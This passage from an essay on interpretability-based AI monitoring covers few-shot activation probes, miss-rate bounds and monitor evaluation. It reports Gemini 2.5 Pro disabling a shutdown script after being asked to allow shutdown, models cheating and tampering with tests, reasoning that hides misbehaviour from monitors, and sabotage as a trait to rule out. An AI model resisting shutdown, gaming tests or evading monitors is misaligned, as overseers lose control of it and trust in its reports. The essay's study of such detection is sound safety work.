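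The case for reading activations is therefore strongest when the output and the written reasoning leave something out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic now considers this urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team has shifted its focus substantially from fully explaining networks towards catching misbehaviour that models don't put into words and finding its cause.

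Confirmed examples of such misbehaviour are likely to be rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on one to ten positive examples to recognise spam and dishonest answers on the MASK benchmark. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples worked better than keeping the two classes equal. It raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty among the five best kinds of probe. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but too many made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes learned the language model's style. Larger models generally needed fewer examples.

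This is encouraging for anyone who has to build a monitor quickly. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is a simple concept and that success on it doesn't guarantee success on new and complex misalignment. The title's "reliable" is also generous, because a handful of examples may be enough to train a probe but can't show how often it misses. If a detector catches all *n* of the independent cases available for testing, its miss rate *m* could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as the value that satisfies

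$$(1-m)^n = 0.05$$

If a monitor catches all three cases it is tested on, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. With ten cases and no misses, the upper bound is 26%. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 cases without a miss, and none of them can come from the training set.

### Flagging cases for people to review

Suppose a company records 100,000 runs, 100 of which involve cheating, and its staff can read 1,000. If a monitor selects 1,000 runs that include 60 of the cheating ones, 94% of what the staff read will be innocent, but they will find about sixty times as many cases as they would by reading at random. False alarms are tolerable as long as the staff have time to read them. Some misses are tolerable too if the same cheat keeps recurring, because one confirmed case can lead engineers to the faulty test that allows it.

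To judge whether a monitor is useful, the company needs its precision and recall at the chosen threshold, measured on the kind of runs the company really has, and the results of cheaper methods for comparison. This evidence matters much more than what the unit encodes.

### Explaining an incident

An investigator can accept a tool that can't explain most incidents, but a wrong explanation of the incident being investigated could lead to the wrong fix. Nanda and colleagues describe a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in an environment that would shut it down if it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it, although the behaviour looks like self-preservation. Once the prompt said that shutdown took absolute priority,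 the model always complied.

Monitors labelled "self-preservation" and "conflicting instructions" could have flagged the same runs, but only the second label would have led anyone to rewrite the prompt. Explaining the behaviour therefore requires a test that can distinguish between the labels, preferably by changing the suspected cause. Even the Gemini test isn't quite conclusive, because a clear order might also override a weak preference for staying on.

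### Ruling out a trait

Assurance that a model lacks a trait, such as a willingness to sabotage its developers, reverses the priorities. A false alarm costs an investigation, but a miss could let a dangerous model into use. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability *p* that a model has the trait. The detector stays silent on a share *m* of models that have it and, for simplicity, never raises a false alarm. After silence, the probability is

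$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)}$$

If *p* is 10% and the detector misses 5% of such models, a negative result lowers the probability to about 0.6%. If it misses 60%, the probability is still about 6%. If it can't detect this form of the trait at all, a negative result doesn't change the probability. An auditor who doesn't know the miss rate can't tell how much a negative result should lower the probability.

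The miss rate also has to be measured on the relevant kind of case. The combined detector from Jiang and colleagues found 99% of shortcuts while flagging 1% of honest runs. But detectors trained without examples of test tampering had an AUROC of only 0.76 to 0.82 on it. The first round of marking also skipped runs that seemed to have failed without touching the tests. A miss rate calculated from that round would have left out the 8,413 attempts to cheat that a fuller search added, about a quarter of the final total.

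More quiet runs don't necessarily give better evidence that a trait is absent. If a detector misses 60% of cases at random, it would miss ten in a row only about 0.6% of the time, so ten quiet runs in which the trait should have appeared would be good evidence. But if the detector misses cases because this kind of sabotage never activates the unit it reads, ten thousand quiet runs would give an auditor no more evidence than one.

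Behavioural tests have the same weakness, as Sonnet 4.5's perfect score showed. Shone and Dunlap found another example in models trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity facts. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a low score on questions about those facts didn't show that the models had lost them. Better tools may not fix this weakness soon. When Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda in 2025, he reported that Nanda no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.
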